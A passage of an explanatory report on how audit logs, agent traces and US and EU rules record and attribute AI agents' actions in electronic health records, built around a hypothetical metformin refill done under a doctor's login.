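# Audit trails for AI agent actions on electronic health records

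## What an audit trail records when an AI agent uses a patient record

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a health provider uses to keep and change its patients' records. Nearly every EHR also keeps an audit log, which automatically records who opened or changed what, and when. Hospitals first used these logs to investigate security breaches. Researchers now use them to study how clinicians work, and lawyers use them in malpractice cases.

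Hospitals have begun to let AI agents work in electronic health records (EHRs). An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as reading a record or drafting an order. It often does this under a clinician's login, and much of its activity takes place in systems other than the EHR. An investigator therefore has to combine several logs to find out what happened, and the combined set is the audit trail. Some authors use "audit log" and "audit trail" as synonyms, which causes little confusion when only one system is involved. The aim is attribution, which means linking a logged action to the person or software that performed it and to whoever authorised it.

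### The EHR's own log

Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, define the audit log as the metadata and details of every user interaction within the EHR. Each entry covers the viewer, the action, the time and the patient record. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, print some real entries from the log of Epic, a large American EHR company, with code letters and numbers in place of names. Four of them look like this (the originals also carry the date):

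| Worker | Patient | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | FLOWSHEETS DATA SAVED | 2:14:25 |
| A | 1 | CHART REVIEW OTHER ORDERS TAB SELECTED | 2:18:23 |
| A | 1 | CHART REVIEW MEDICATIONS TAB SELECTED | 2:22:23 |
| B | 2 | SNAPSHOT REPORT VIEWED | 6:33:11 |

An audit log records views of a patient record as well as changes to it. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* adds that logs track logins, printing and the place of access, and notes that casual users of the EHR never see any of this information. In four months of log entries from one neonatal intensive care unit, Li and colleagues found 2,840,249 actions by 3,303 workers on the records of 382 patients, or roughly 7,400 actions per patient.

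Still, an entry shows that an event happened in the software and little else. Worker A selected the medications tab at 2:22:23, but may have studied the list or only glanced at it. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of research based on such logs, counted the limitations that researchers reported. In 22 articles, they noted that logs miss clinical activity outside the EHR. In 15 they wanted other methods to study context and motivation, and in 13 they found too little detail to follow complex workflows. Huilgol and colleagues explain that timings also mislead, because a doctor who leaves a session open while seeing a patient looks busy, and one with several windows open at once may look idle. Unreliable timings matter when anyone uses the log to judge how carefully clinicians review AI drafts.

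Researchers could tolerate these gaps because they could usually assume the name in the first column belonged to a person at a keyboard. Software had its own logins, called service accounts, but the log lists those under their own names.

### What an agent adds

Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a post for the trade association of EHR companies, describe an agent as repeating a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes, hands the task to a person or stops. In their example of a colonoscopy referral, a writing assistant drafts a scheduling message, while an agent could find the eligible patient, verify the required information, make contact, offer appointment slots, book one and trigger the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless it flags a problem. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic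 medical centres, gives the example of an agent updating a medication list while a human nominally supervises but does not approve each action.

Inside the loop, the agent software sends a request to a language model and gets a response, an exchange known as a model call. The response may contain an instruction to use a tool, a function outside the model that, for example, fetches a lab result or saves a draft. The agent software runs the tool, adds the result to its next model call and continues, retrying if something fails. None of this requires a user to click anything, and only the steps that access the EHR can leave an entry in the EHR's log.

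Agents also take these steps faster than anyone can watch. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that the record therefore "itself becomes the supervision mechanism" and has to grow from single entries into a sequence. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly describes what it calls a causal decision path, which connects the prompts, retrieved information, tool uses, policy decisions and delegations that led to an action. No single log in an ordinary hospital contains all of these records.

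### Dr Osei's refill

In a hypothetical case, Dr Osei, a primary care doctor, asks an agent to prepare a refill of metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors prescribe based partly on kidney function. The hospital lets the agent act with Dr Osei's login and permissions, an arrangement called delegated identity.

The agent makes three model calls. The first returns a list of what to fetch: the medication list, the latest kidney test and the last visit note. The agent reads these records. The second call includes what the agent read and returns a draft order. The third returns a short message asking Dr Osei for approval, and the agent saves the draft and posts the message together. Four seconds later, the EHR records a signature under Dr Osei's login.

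Suppose that this EHR logs an agent's steps just as it logs a person's clicks. Its audit log then contains five new entries:

| User | Patient | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osei | 4471 | Open medication list | 9:14:05 |
| Osei | 4471 | Open lab result (kidney function) | 9:14:05 |
| Osei | 4471 | Open visit note | 9:14:06 |
| Osei | 4471 | Save draft order | 9:14:15 |
| Osei | 4471 | Sign order | 9:14:19 |

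### Four more logs of the same task

The agent in this example reaches the record through a data interface, a server that answers requests from other programs. Most such interfaces follow FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the common standard for exchanging health data. The interface has its own log, held by whoever runs the server, either the hospital or a cloud company working for it. According to Microsoft's *Logging for Azure Health Data Services*, the company's service logs the caller's network address and the address of the requested data whenever a user or an application gets access. The listed fields include the caller's identity, the issuer of that identity, the type of data and a correlation ID, a code for matching related entries. For the refill, this log would contain three reads and one saved draft. It might also contain the network address of a server instead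 of the computer in Dr Osei's office, which would be a useful clue that software was at work. It would not show why the agent requested the data or where the data went next.

FHIR's standard format for such entries can record much more. In HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, part of a draft of the standard's sixth release, an "agent" is any participant in an event, human or software. One entry could list Dr Osei as a practitioner and the refill agent as a device, and mark Dr Osei as the requester. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, a guide to using the format, allows several participants per event but only one initiator. The format also has fields for the policy that allowed a participant to take part and for the workflow authorisation behind the event, but these fields and the requester mark are optional. An entry needs only a type of event, a recording time, one identified participant and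 the identity of the system reporting it. A hospital could therefore name Dr Osei, omit the refill agent and the optional fields, and still comply with the format.

Neither of these logs contains the model calls. An organisation can log them by routing them all through a single server, called a model gateway. The hospital's IT department would normally hold this log. It could be the most detailed of the five because, depending on a setting, it can include the text about the patient that the model received in the refill's second call and the draft it returned. Amazon's cloud service for language models, Bedrock, can do a similar job. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that customers can collect the full request, response and metadata of each supported call. The feature is off by default, so if nobody at the hospital had switched it on before 9:14,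 nobody can recover the three calls from it. Even a complete gateway log stops at the model's response, so it contains neither the saved order nor the signature.

The agent trace comes closest to the sequence that Roberts and Kowalczyk want. It is the agent software's own record of its model calls, tool uses, retries and hand-overs, and whoever operates the agent holds it. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has drafted a format for agent traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide for the agent's name, ID and version, a conversation ID, the model, and the number of input and output tokens (the fragments of text by which vendors measure use). Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* add the name of each tool and the type of any error. An investigator could learn from such a trace which version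 of the agent handled the refill and that its kidney-test tool ran without an error.

The kidney result itself would probably be missing. By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs because they are sensitive and often large, and a developer has to opt in to record what went into a tool or came out of it. This default is sensible for most software, but it makes an investigator's work harder. A full trace would contain a second copy of parts of the patient's record, with its own privacy risks. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace. *Agent-Native Applications* suggests redaction, retention limits or summaries. The agent conventions, which still have "Development" status, also have no dedicated field for the patient or for the person who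 set the task, so a developer would have to add both.

The last source of evidence, and one that is easy to forget, is the bill from the company that supplies the model. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* lets a customer's administrator group token counts by model, workspace and API key, the credential that a program presents when it makes a call. It reports token counts for intervals as short as a minute, but costs only by day. A sample cost line from Anthropic covers one day, one workspace, one model and one type of token, with an amount of 123.78912 US cents. Three short calls about metformin could not be picked out of a total like that, and the report has no field for a patient. The report is still useful because the vendor compiles it separately from the agent trace. If the vendor counted tokens on the agent's key at 9:14 and the trace shows no model calls in that minute, the trace is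 incomplete.

Quite possibly, no single organisation holds all five logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers of agents should build logging that captures inputs, tool uses, outputs and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. The organisations that deploy agents should configure the logs and protect them against tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them should keep the trail coherent across company boundaries. This last duty is difficult because the interface's log has a correlation ID, the trace has a conversation ID and the bill has an API key. Unless someone has arranged for a shared identifier, an investigator has to match the entries by their timestamps.

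### Five questions about who did what

Establishing who did what means answering several questions that need different evidence. Someone investigating the refill can tell from the EHR's log alone which account acted and most of what it viewed or changed.

1. **Which account acted?** Dr Osei's, in all five entries.

2. **Was a person or an agent using it?** The log has no field for this. Three records opened within two seconds do suggest software, but a screen that loads several items at once could leave the same pattern. The signature is more troubling. If the agent's permissions extend to signing, the last entry would look the same whether Dr Osei clicked the button or the agent did.

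3. **What did the user of the account read or change?** The log lists three items read, one draft saved and one order signed. It leaves open what the agent passed on to the model. The agent may have opened the kidney test and then dropped the result from the second call, in which case the draft took no account of it.

4. **On whose authority?** The EHR accepted Dr Osei's permissions, and that is all the entries establish. They contain no sign that Dr Osei asked for this refill for this patient. Evidence of the request, if it exists, is in the agent trace or the gateway's log. How much of this a hospital has to record is partly a matter of law, and the rules in the United States and the European Union differ.

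5. **Did anyone check the result?** There is a sign-off, the clinician's recorded act of accepting an order, and it came four seconds after the draft. That is very little time to compare a dose with a kidney result. But Dr Osei may have looked at the same result an hour earlier, or know the patient well. The interval is a reason to ask Dr Osei and does not settle the matter.

### Whether the log can be trusted

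All five answers depend on the entries being genuine and on none being missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats these as separate properties, integrity and completeness. Software companies can do a lot to protect integrity with a tamper-evident log, which lets an auditor detect later changes to its entries. Such a log does not ensure completeness, because protecting existing entries cannot recover an action that the software never logged.

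The same work describes two features of agents that make this worse. An agent's actions may leave no record outside its own log, and the agent itself often records the approvals it receives. If a line in the agent trace were the only evidence that Dr Osei approved the refill, the proof of human control would come from the software that the human was supposed to control. The signature in the EHR's log is better evidence because a separate system wrote it, but it doesn't establish who signed, since the login is shared.

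Overlap between logs helps for the same reason. HL7 recommends that every system involved in an event record it, so it expects duplicate entries. It treats a missing participant or a conflict between entries as a sign of a security problem. In the refill example, the three reads in the EHR's log should match three reads in the data interface's log and three tool uses in the agent trace. If the interface's log has a fourth read, such as one of a psychiatric note, someone at the hospital has to find out why the other two logs lack it.

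## What US and EU law requires to be logged

No law in the United States or the European Union clearly requires a hospital to keep all five of the logs that Dr Osei's refill could produce. US federal rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data, and a separate certification scheme specifies what EHR software must be able to log. The EU has passed laws that will require the logs of some AI systems to be kept, starting in December 2027 at the earliest, and will give patients the right, from 2029, to find out who opened their records. None of these rules clearly requires an entry that distinguishes an agent from the person it acts for.

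### The HIPAA Security Rule

The main US rule is the Security Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to most health providers, to insurers and to their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. A vendor that runs an AI agent on a hospital's records is normally a business associate.

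The audit requirement in *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulation) is a single sentence. It requires organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems that contain or use" electronic patient data, but does not specify which events or fields to record, or in what format. Section 164.306 lets each organisation choose measures that suit its size, infrastructure, budget and risks.

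The rule covers any system that contains or uses patient data, including the software that runs the agent and a model gateway that receives a kidney result. Logging only the EHR is therefore hard to defend once a hospital uses an agent. But the hospital could comply at the gateway by logging very little, perhaps only that a certain API key made a call at 9:14. The rule doesn't require it to keep the text sent to the model or the draft that came back.

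The Security Rule requires audit controls and unique user identification, according to the rule's summary table as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. Automatic logoff and encryption are only "addressable", which means that an organisation may use an equivalent measure, or none, if it documents why the standard one would be unreasonable.

### Persons, users and software programs

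Section 164.312 describes whoever is using a system in three different ways. The access-control standard limits access to "persons or software programs" that have access rights. The identification requirement concerns "user identity", and the authentication standard applies to "a person or entity" seeking access. Section 164.304 defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, which leaves it uncertain whether software can be a user.

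An agent with its own service account raises few problems under the regulation, because the account has its own access rights and a unique name. Delegated identity is harder to fit to the rule. A hospital could argue that Dr Osei is the user and the agent is a tool that needs no login of its own, much like the browser in which Dr Osei reads the chart. The counter-argument is that an agent, unlike a browser, chooses which records to open. The regulation requires unique names for "identifying and tracking" users, and a name that two actors share doesn't show which of them acted.

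The counter-argument seems to fit the rule's purpose better, but the browser argument is at least as consistent with its wording, since the drafters mentioned software programs in one standard and left them out of the next. If the counter-argument is right, a hospital breaches a required specification when it lets an agent work under a clinician's login without marking which steps were the agent's.

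Even then, the hospital would only have to give the agent an identifier. Section 164.312 does not require it to link the agent's actions to the person who asked for them. A log could attribute three reads and a draft to "refill agent" without naming Dr Osei and still satisfy the strict reading. When hospitals move agents from clinicians' logins to service accounts, their logs can therefore gain a record of which agent acted but lose the record of who asked it to.

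The authentication standard has a similar gap. It requires procedures to verify that whoever seeks access "is the one claimed". When the refill agent presents Dr Osei's credentials, the EHR can confirm that they are genuine. But the regulation has no category for software acting with Dr Osei's permission, so it is unclear whether the agent is "the one claimed".

### The duty to review logs, and how long to keep them

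Section 164.308 also requires procedures for regularly reviewing records of system activity, such as audit logs and access reports. It does not specify a review interval or sample size.

HHS enforced this duty through a $5.5 million settlement, announced in February 2017, with Memorial Healthcare System, which runs hospitals in Florida. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records daily for a year, affecting about 80,000 people. According to HHS, Memorial had failed to review activity regularly, even though its own risk analyses had identified the danger for several years.

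Agents make this kind of review harder. Reviewers commonly look for unusual patterns, such as a login that opens far more records than its owner's job requires or that is active at three in the morning. An agent working through refill requests overnight under Dr Osei's name would produce the same pattern for legitimate reasons. If a hospital learns to ignore that pattern, it will also miss someone using Dr Osei's stolen password, unless the log entries show which actions were the agent's.

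How long a hospital must keep its logs is disputed. Section 164.316 requires it to keep documentation for six years, including its security policies and procedures and a written record of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the Security Rule requires it to document. Some argue that this includes logs, because they are records of activity that the rule requires. Others reply that the rule requires a mechanism for recording activity, not documentation of every click. On that view, a hospital must keep its logging policy and the reports of its reviews for six years, but may choose a shorter period for the log entries.

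The narrower view fits the wording better. Many hospitals would still be wise to keep the entries for six years, because HHS can seek penalties for a violation up to six years after it happened, and a hospital without logs would have trouble defending itself. Malpractice suits are another reason to keep them. Agent traces with full text are larger and more sensitive than click entries, so keeping them carries much more burden and risk. A hospital might reasonably keep the EHR's log for six years and the text of model calls for less, but it should put that policy in writing, since the policy certainly counts as documentation.

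### The 2025 proposal to rewrite the Security Rule

A proposal HHS published in January 2025 would answer some of these questions. It would replace the sentence on audit controls with a longer standard on audit trails and system logs, including real-time monitoring. It would also require a unique identifier for every user and every "technology asset". The proposed definition of a technology asset includes software, so an agent would probably need its own identifier.

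The proposal is not law. The eCFR's text of section 164.312, current to 9 July 2026, still has the old wording, last amended in January 2013. The law firm McDermott reports in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) that the 2026 edition of the government's agenda of planned rules lists the proposal as a "long-term action" and projects final action for July 2027. The previous edition projected May 2026. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, reports in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that the proposal's earlier status was "final rule stage".

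The new date is uncertain. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that agenda dates are planning estimates and that organisations must follow the existing rule in the meantime. Opposition has been heavy. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describe a December 2025 letter in which more than 100 health care organisations urged HHS to withdraw the proposal. The EHR Association, a trade association of EHR companies, was still criticising the draft on 4 November 2026. Its *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that the proposal ties passwords and encryption to "authoritative sources" without naming any.

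In November 2026, HHS finalised changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule, including free transfers of records to health apps and a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The Security Rule's audit requirement did not change.

### What certified EHR software must be able to log

The logging requirements for the software itself are much more precise. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a programme that certifies EHR products against a list of criteria. ONC calls the programme voluntary in its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final version of its latest revision. But hospitals without certified software lose some of their Medicare payments, so nearly all buy it.

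The main criterion for logs is "auditable events and tamper-resistance". It requires a certified product to record actions on health information by default. If the product allows the log to be switched off, only a limited set of users may be able to do so, and the log must record the change. The software must be unable to change, overwrite or delete entries, and it must be able to detect whether someone has altered the log, which makes the log tamper-evident, at least in a basic form. A second criterion requires the product to produce audit reports for a chosen period and to sort the entries by each type of data in them, so a privacy officer can find every logged action on one patient's record in a given week. A third criterion, "auditing actions on health information", is a shorter version of the first and applies to products that do less than a full EHR.

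The fields come from ASTM E2147-18, a 2018 standard for audit logs in health information systems from the standards body ASTM International. At the core of an entry are:

- the date and time of the event
- the identity of the patient
- the identity of the user
- the type of action, such as an addition, deletion, change, query, print or copy
- which of the patient's data the user accessed

ONC's rules also require logging changes to users' privileges, which could be useful in a case involving an agent. If someone at the hospital used the certified EHR to give the refill agent permission to sign orders the week before the incident, the log should contain that change.

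Dr Osei's five entries would meet these requirements with a little more detail. The weakness is that the user field holds only one identity. An EHR can record "Osei" there for every step the agent takes and still pass certification. The core fields don't include the agent, the model or the request behind the action, although a company may add them.

ONC certification concerns what a product can do and sets no retention period for logs. The hospital's duties come from HIPAA. The certification criteria don't cover model gateways or agents that run outside the EHR, because neither needs to be a certified product. They do cover the data interface, because a product that ONC certifies for its interface must also meet an audit criterion.

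### HTI-5 kept the audit criteria

On 29 December 2025, ONC published a deregulatory proposal, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, including these. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* marks the criteria for auditable events, audit reports, authentication and access control with the word "Remove". Drummond Group, a company that tests health software, noted in *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* that these criteria had served as a baseline check on authentication, encryption and audit logging in certified products.

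ONC argued generally that it was removing criteria that were outdated or duplicated other regulations, according to The National Law Review's *The HTI-5 Proposed Rules* (2026). The audit log criteria only partly overlap with HIPAA. HIPAA requires the hospital to record activity, while the certification rules require the software company to sell it a product that can do so. Without the certification requirement, a large hospital could demand this capability in its contract, but a small one would have less bargaining power.

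Commenters made much the same argument about HTI-5. HHS had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but dropped the plan after most commenters opposed it, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter. Providers, especially small and rural ones, had worried that they would have to verify these functions themselves and that software companies might drop them to save money. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the version ONC released on 26 October 2026 removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 intact. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, writes that ONC preserved the foundational privacy and security requirements.

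HTI-5 leaves the logging requirements in place. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and some parts on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's report to Congress on the rule.

HTI-5 did remove another kind of evidence about AI. Certified products that offered predictive decision support previously had to show clinicians a "model card" with information on a tool's training data, validation and funding. Pennic reports that ONC has abolished this requirement, along with the audits of how companies monitor their models for declining accuracy. A model card describes a tool in general, so it would not have shown what the refill agent did at 9:14, but it might have helped an investigator find out whether the vendor had tested the tool on patients with poor kidney function.

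ONC intends the programme to favour FHIR interfaces that allow more than reading. It also hopes to accommodate the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside data and tools. If more agents write to records through such interfaces, the interface's log will become more important. An earlier change to the programme was to extend the audit criteria to products certified for decision support from January 2028, according to Alabama HIMSS, a regional association of health technology professionals. HTI-5 has since revised the decision-support criterion.

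### Texas requires review but no log

Federal law does not generally require clinicians to check what an AI system writes in a record, but Texas law does when they use AI for diagnostic purposes. Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect on 1 September 2025, allows a health care practitioner to use AI this way if they act within the scope of their licence, the use does not break another law, and they review all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also tell patients about the use of AI.

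The review duty is a condition of using AI for diagnostic purposes and doesn't cover everything that AI writes. The law counts recommendations on a course of treatment as diagnostic if they are based on the patient's medical record. That probably includes Dr Osei's agent, which reads a kidney result and proposes a dose of metformin, but probably not an agent that only books the next appointment.

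The law does not require the review to be logged. A Texas practitioner who wants to prove that it took place would rely on the sign-off in the EHR's log, which would be weak proof in the refill case. Breaking the law can cost between $5,000 and $250,000 per violation, depending mainly on whether the violation was negligent, knowing or for financial gain. Clinicians therefore have good reason to want a log that shows more than a signature.

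### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that require logs specifically because a system uses AI. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems and are split between the provider and the deployer. The provider, usually a software company, develops the system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, usually a hospital, uses the system.

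Article 12 concerns design. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
2. helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale
3. helping the deployer monitor it in use

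Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law, however, forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The ten-year period elsewhere in the Act applies to technical documentation, not to logs.

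Article 12 does not list the fields that a clinical agent's logs must contain. For most remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, the Act requires logs to record the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The verifier's identity is the kind of entry that would help most in the refill case, but the Act requires it only for biometrics.

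It is debatable how much of the audit trail Article 12 covers. An agent trace is the clearest example of a log that the system generates automatically, and whichever party stores it, vendor or hospital, must keep it for six months. A gateway log is a less clear case, because the gateway may serve dozens of applications and belong to the hospital's IT department. It is then doubtful that the high-risk system generated the log. The EHR's own log is even less likely to be covered. A hospital could therefore keep the trace for as long as the Act requires but delete, after a month, the gateway entries that someone could have used to check it.

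### Which clinical agents count as high-risk

Most clinical agents that qualify as high-risk will do so because they are medical devices. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess it. These laws include the Medical Device Regulation, which generally places software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. Devices in those classes need an outside assessment.

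Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose. If the manufacturer advertises that the refill agent checks kidney function and suggests a dose, the agent supplies information for a treatment decision and is probably high-risk. If the agent only copies the last prescription into a new form, it probably isn't a medical device. Software for scheduling, billing or transcribing a consultation generally isn't one either. Many of the agents now working in EHRs do such administrative tasks, and the Act's logging articles will not apply to them, however many records they open.

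A system can also be classified as high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list includes systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone is eligible for health services. A provider can avoid this classification if its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people.

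Hospitals that build their own agents may have a third way to stay outside the high-risk category. Under the Medical Device Regulation, devices that a health institution makes and uses itself are exempt from most requirements, including the outside assessment, if they meet conditions such as having no equivalent on the market. Without a required outside assessment, the agent seems not to meet the test in Article 6(1). The same agent could then be high-risk if a company sells it but not if a hospital's own engineers write it, although the need for logs is the same.

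### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for medical devices and other regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The duties will therefore apply to an emergency triage agent from December 2027 and to Dr Osei's agent, if it counts as a medical device, from August 2028.

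The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when its rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though it sets a final compliance deadline for systems intended for public authorities. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the medical device rules to move devices to a different part of the Act, where the logging articles would no longer apply to them directly. A hospital that buys an agent in 2026 and wants logs from it should therefore require them in the contract.

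### The European Health Data Space

The second EU law, the European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327), has been in force since March 2025. It sets common rules for EHR systems and for patients' access to their data. The regulation covers six priority categories of data: patient summaries, electronic prescriptions, records of dispensed medicines, medical images, test results and discharge reports.

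Every EHR system within the EU regulation's scope must contain a "European logging software component". For each access event or group of events, it must record which healthcare provider or other individual had access, which categories of data they saw, the date and time, and where the data came from. The system must also offer tools for analysing the log or let a hospital connect outside software to do so. Companies must meet these requirements to sell an EHR system in the EU, whereas US certification is voluntary.

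The regulation defines an EHR system broadly, as one that lets health professionals or patients store, view, edit or exchange data in the priority categories. An agent that drafts prescriptions might fit that definition on its own. A maker of medical devices or high-risk AI that advertises compatibility with these EHR components must meet the logging requirements even if its product does not fit the definition.

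Article 9 gives patients the right to know who accessed their data through the services health professionals use to view it, when they did so, and which data they saw. The information is free, may come as an automatic notification, and must remain available for at least three years after each access. Member states can restrict the right in exceptional cases, such as a danger to the health professional.

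This goes beyond what Europeans can demand under general data protection law. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why someone consulted their data, but usually not which employee consulted it. It also goes beyond HIPAA, which entitles patients to a list of some disclosures from the past six years, excluding those made for treatment. In 2011, HHS proposed letting patients see who had opened their electronic records, but it never finalised the proposal.

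Like the American rules, the right does not ensure that patients can see an agent's involvement. The logging component records providers and "other individuals", so Dr Osei's patient would see that Dr Osei opened the kidney result at 9:14:05. That entry would identify the account correctly but omit the agent. Member states and the Commission could still require logs to identify agents when they settle the technical details, since the regulation sets only a minimum for the fields.

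The regulation generally applies from 26 March 2027, but the patient's right and the logging component start on 26 March 2029 for summaries, prescriptions and dispensing records, and on 26 March 2031 for images, test results and discharge reports. In the refill case, the EU rules would cover the prescription from 2029 and, two years later, the kidney test that the agent should have read before drafting it.

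### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must log | Which fields | For how long | Does it separate an agent from the person it acts for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (in force) | Health providers, insurers and their business associates | None specified; users need unique identifiers | No stated period for logs; six years for documentation, which some apply to logs | No. It mentions software programs only when dealing with access rights |
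| ONC certification with ASTM E2147-18 (in force, kept by HTI-5) | EHR companies must build the function | Time, patient, user, type of action, data accessed, changes to privileges | No period | No. The user field holds one identity |
| Texas SB 1188 (in force) | Nobody; practitioners must review AI-created records when they use AI for diagnostic purposes | None | No period for logs | No |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | None specified for clinical agents; events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | Not expressly. The log belongs to the AI system, but need not name the person |
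| European Health Data Space, logging component (from 26 March 2029 or 2031) | Makers of EHR systems must build the function | Who had access, categories of data, date and time, origin of the data | No single period | No |
| European Health Data Space, Article 9 (same dates) | Services that give patients access to their data must show who opened it | Who had access, date and time, which data | At least three years | No |

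## Agents that act under a clinician's login

By law, hospitals are largely free to decide how their agents log in. A September 2026 survey suggests that many let agents use a clinician's identity at least some of the time. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 35% of their organisations run agents in clinical workflows under delegated clinical identity, 46% mix delegated identity with service accounts, and 16% use service accounts alone.

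Pennic (2026) reports in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* that 28% of healthcare organisations had agents in production, 44% were testing them and 21% planned to deploy some within a year. In 72% of the organisations, staff deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally. Brinsa points out that this doesn't mean 72% of deployments lacked approval, or that every unapproved tool was an agent.

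Vanson Bourne did the survey for Imprivata, which sells access management to hospitals. Six months earlier, Imprivata (2026) had launched a product for managing agents' identities, so it benefits if hospitals worry about them. Brinsa notes that the methodology page describes respondents by type of organisation, bed count and seniority, but omits the fieldwork dates, recruitment method, response rate, any weighting and the questionnaire. A random sample of 250 would give the 35% figure a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, but outsiders can't tell whether the sample was close to random without knowing how respondents were recruited.

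Another problem is that the identity figures add up to 97% of organisations, though only 72% had agents in production or testing. Either Vanson Bourne put the question to a smaller group, or many respondents were describing plans. The survey is fair evidence that borrowing a clinician's identity is common, but only weak evidence of the rate.

The leaders disagree about how much identity systems need to change. Pennic reports that 86% felt confident they could control their agents, but only 17% thought existing identity systems were sufficient without changes. In TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), 48% called their current approach mostly sufficient but in need of adapting. About 20% wanted dedicated identities for agents within existing systems, and 12% wanted a new class of identity.

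Other industries seem to have the same problem. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a cross-industry survey report, found that most agents lack distinct identities and inherit existing permissions. The report's sponsor, Aembit, sells identity management for software.

### The same refill under three arrangements

Dr Osei's metformin refill would leave different entries in the EHR's audit log depending on how the agent logged in.

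An agent acting under Dr Osei's login either works inside a session that Dr Osei has signed in to or uses a credential that the hospital's login system issued in Dr Osei's name. When the agent requests a patient's medication list, the EHR checks whether Dr Osei may see it, returns it and records "Osei" in the user field of the audit log.

With a shared service account, the IT department creates a login for software, here "refill-service", and gives it access to every patient who might need a refill. Dr Osei types the request into the agent's own window. The agent logs in to the EHR as refill-service, and the EHR checks that account's permissions. The EHR receives no information about Dr Osei until the order needs a signature.

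In the third arrangement, the agent has a unique identity, and each request to the EHR names both the agent and Dr Osei. The EHR can check that the agent may draft orders and that Dr Osei may treat this patient, and can log both names.

Assume that in the second and third arrangements the hospital has given the agent no right to sign orders. The user field would then look like this:

| Time | Action | Clinician's login | Shared service account | Separate agent identity |
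|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:14:05 | Open medication list | Osei | refill-service | refill-agent for Osei |
| 9:14:05 | Open lab result (kidney function) | Osei | refill-service | refill-agent for Osei |
| 9:14:06 | Open visit note | Osei | refill-service | refill-agent for Osei |
| 9:14:15 | Save draft order | Osei | refill-service | refill-agent for Osei |
| 9:14:19 | Sign order | Osei | Osei | Osei |

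These entries go some way towards answering an investigator's five questions:

| Question | Clinician's login | Shared service account | Separate agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
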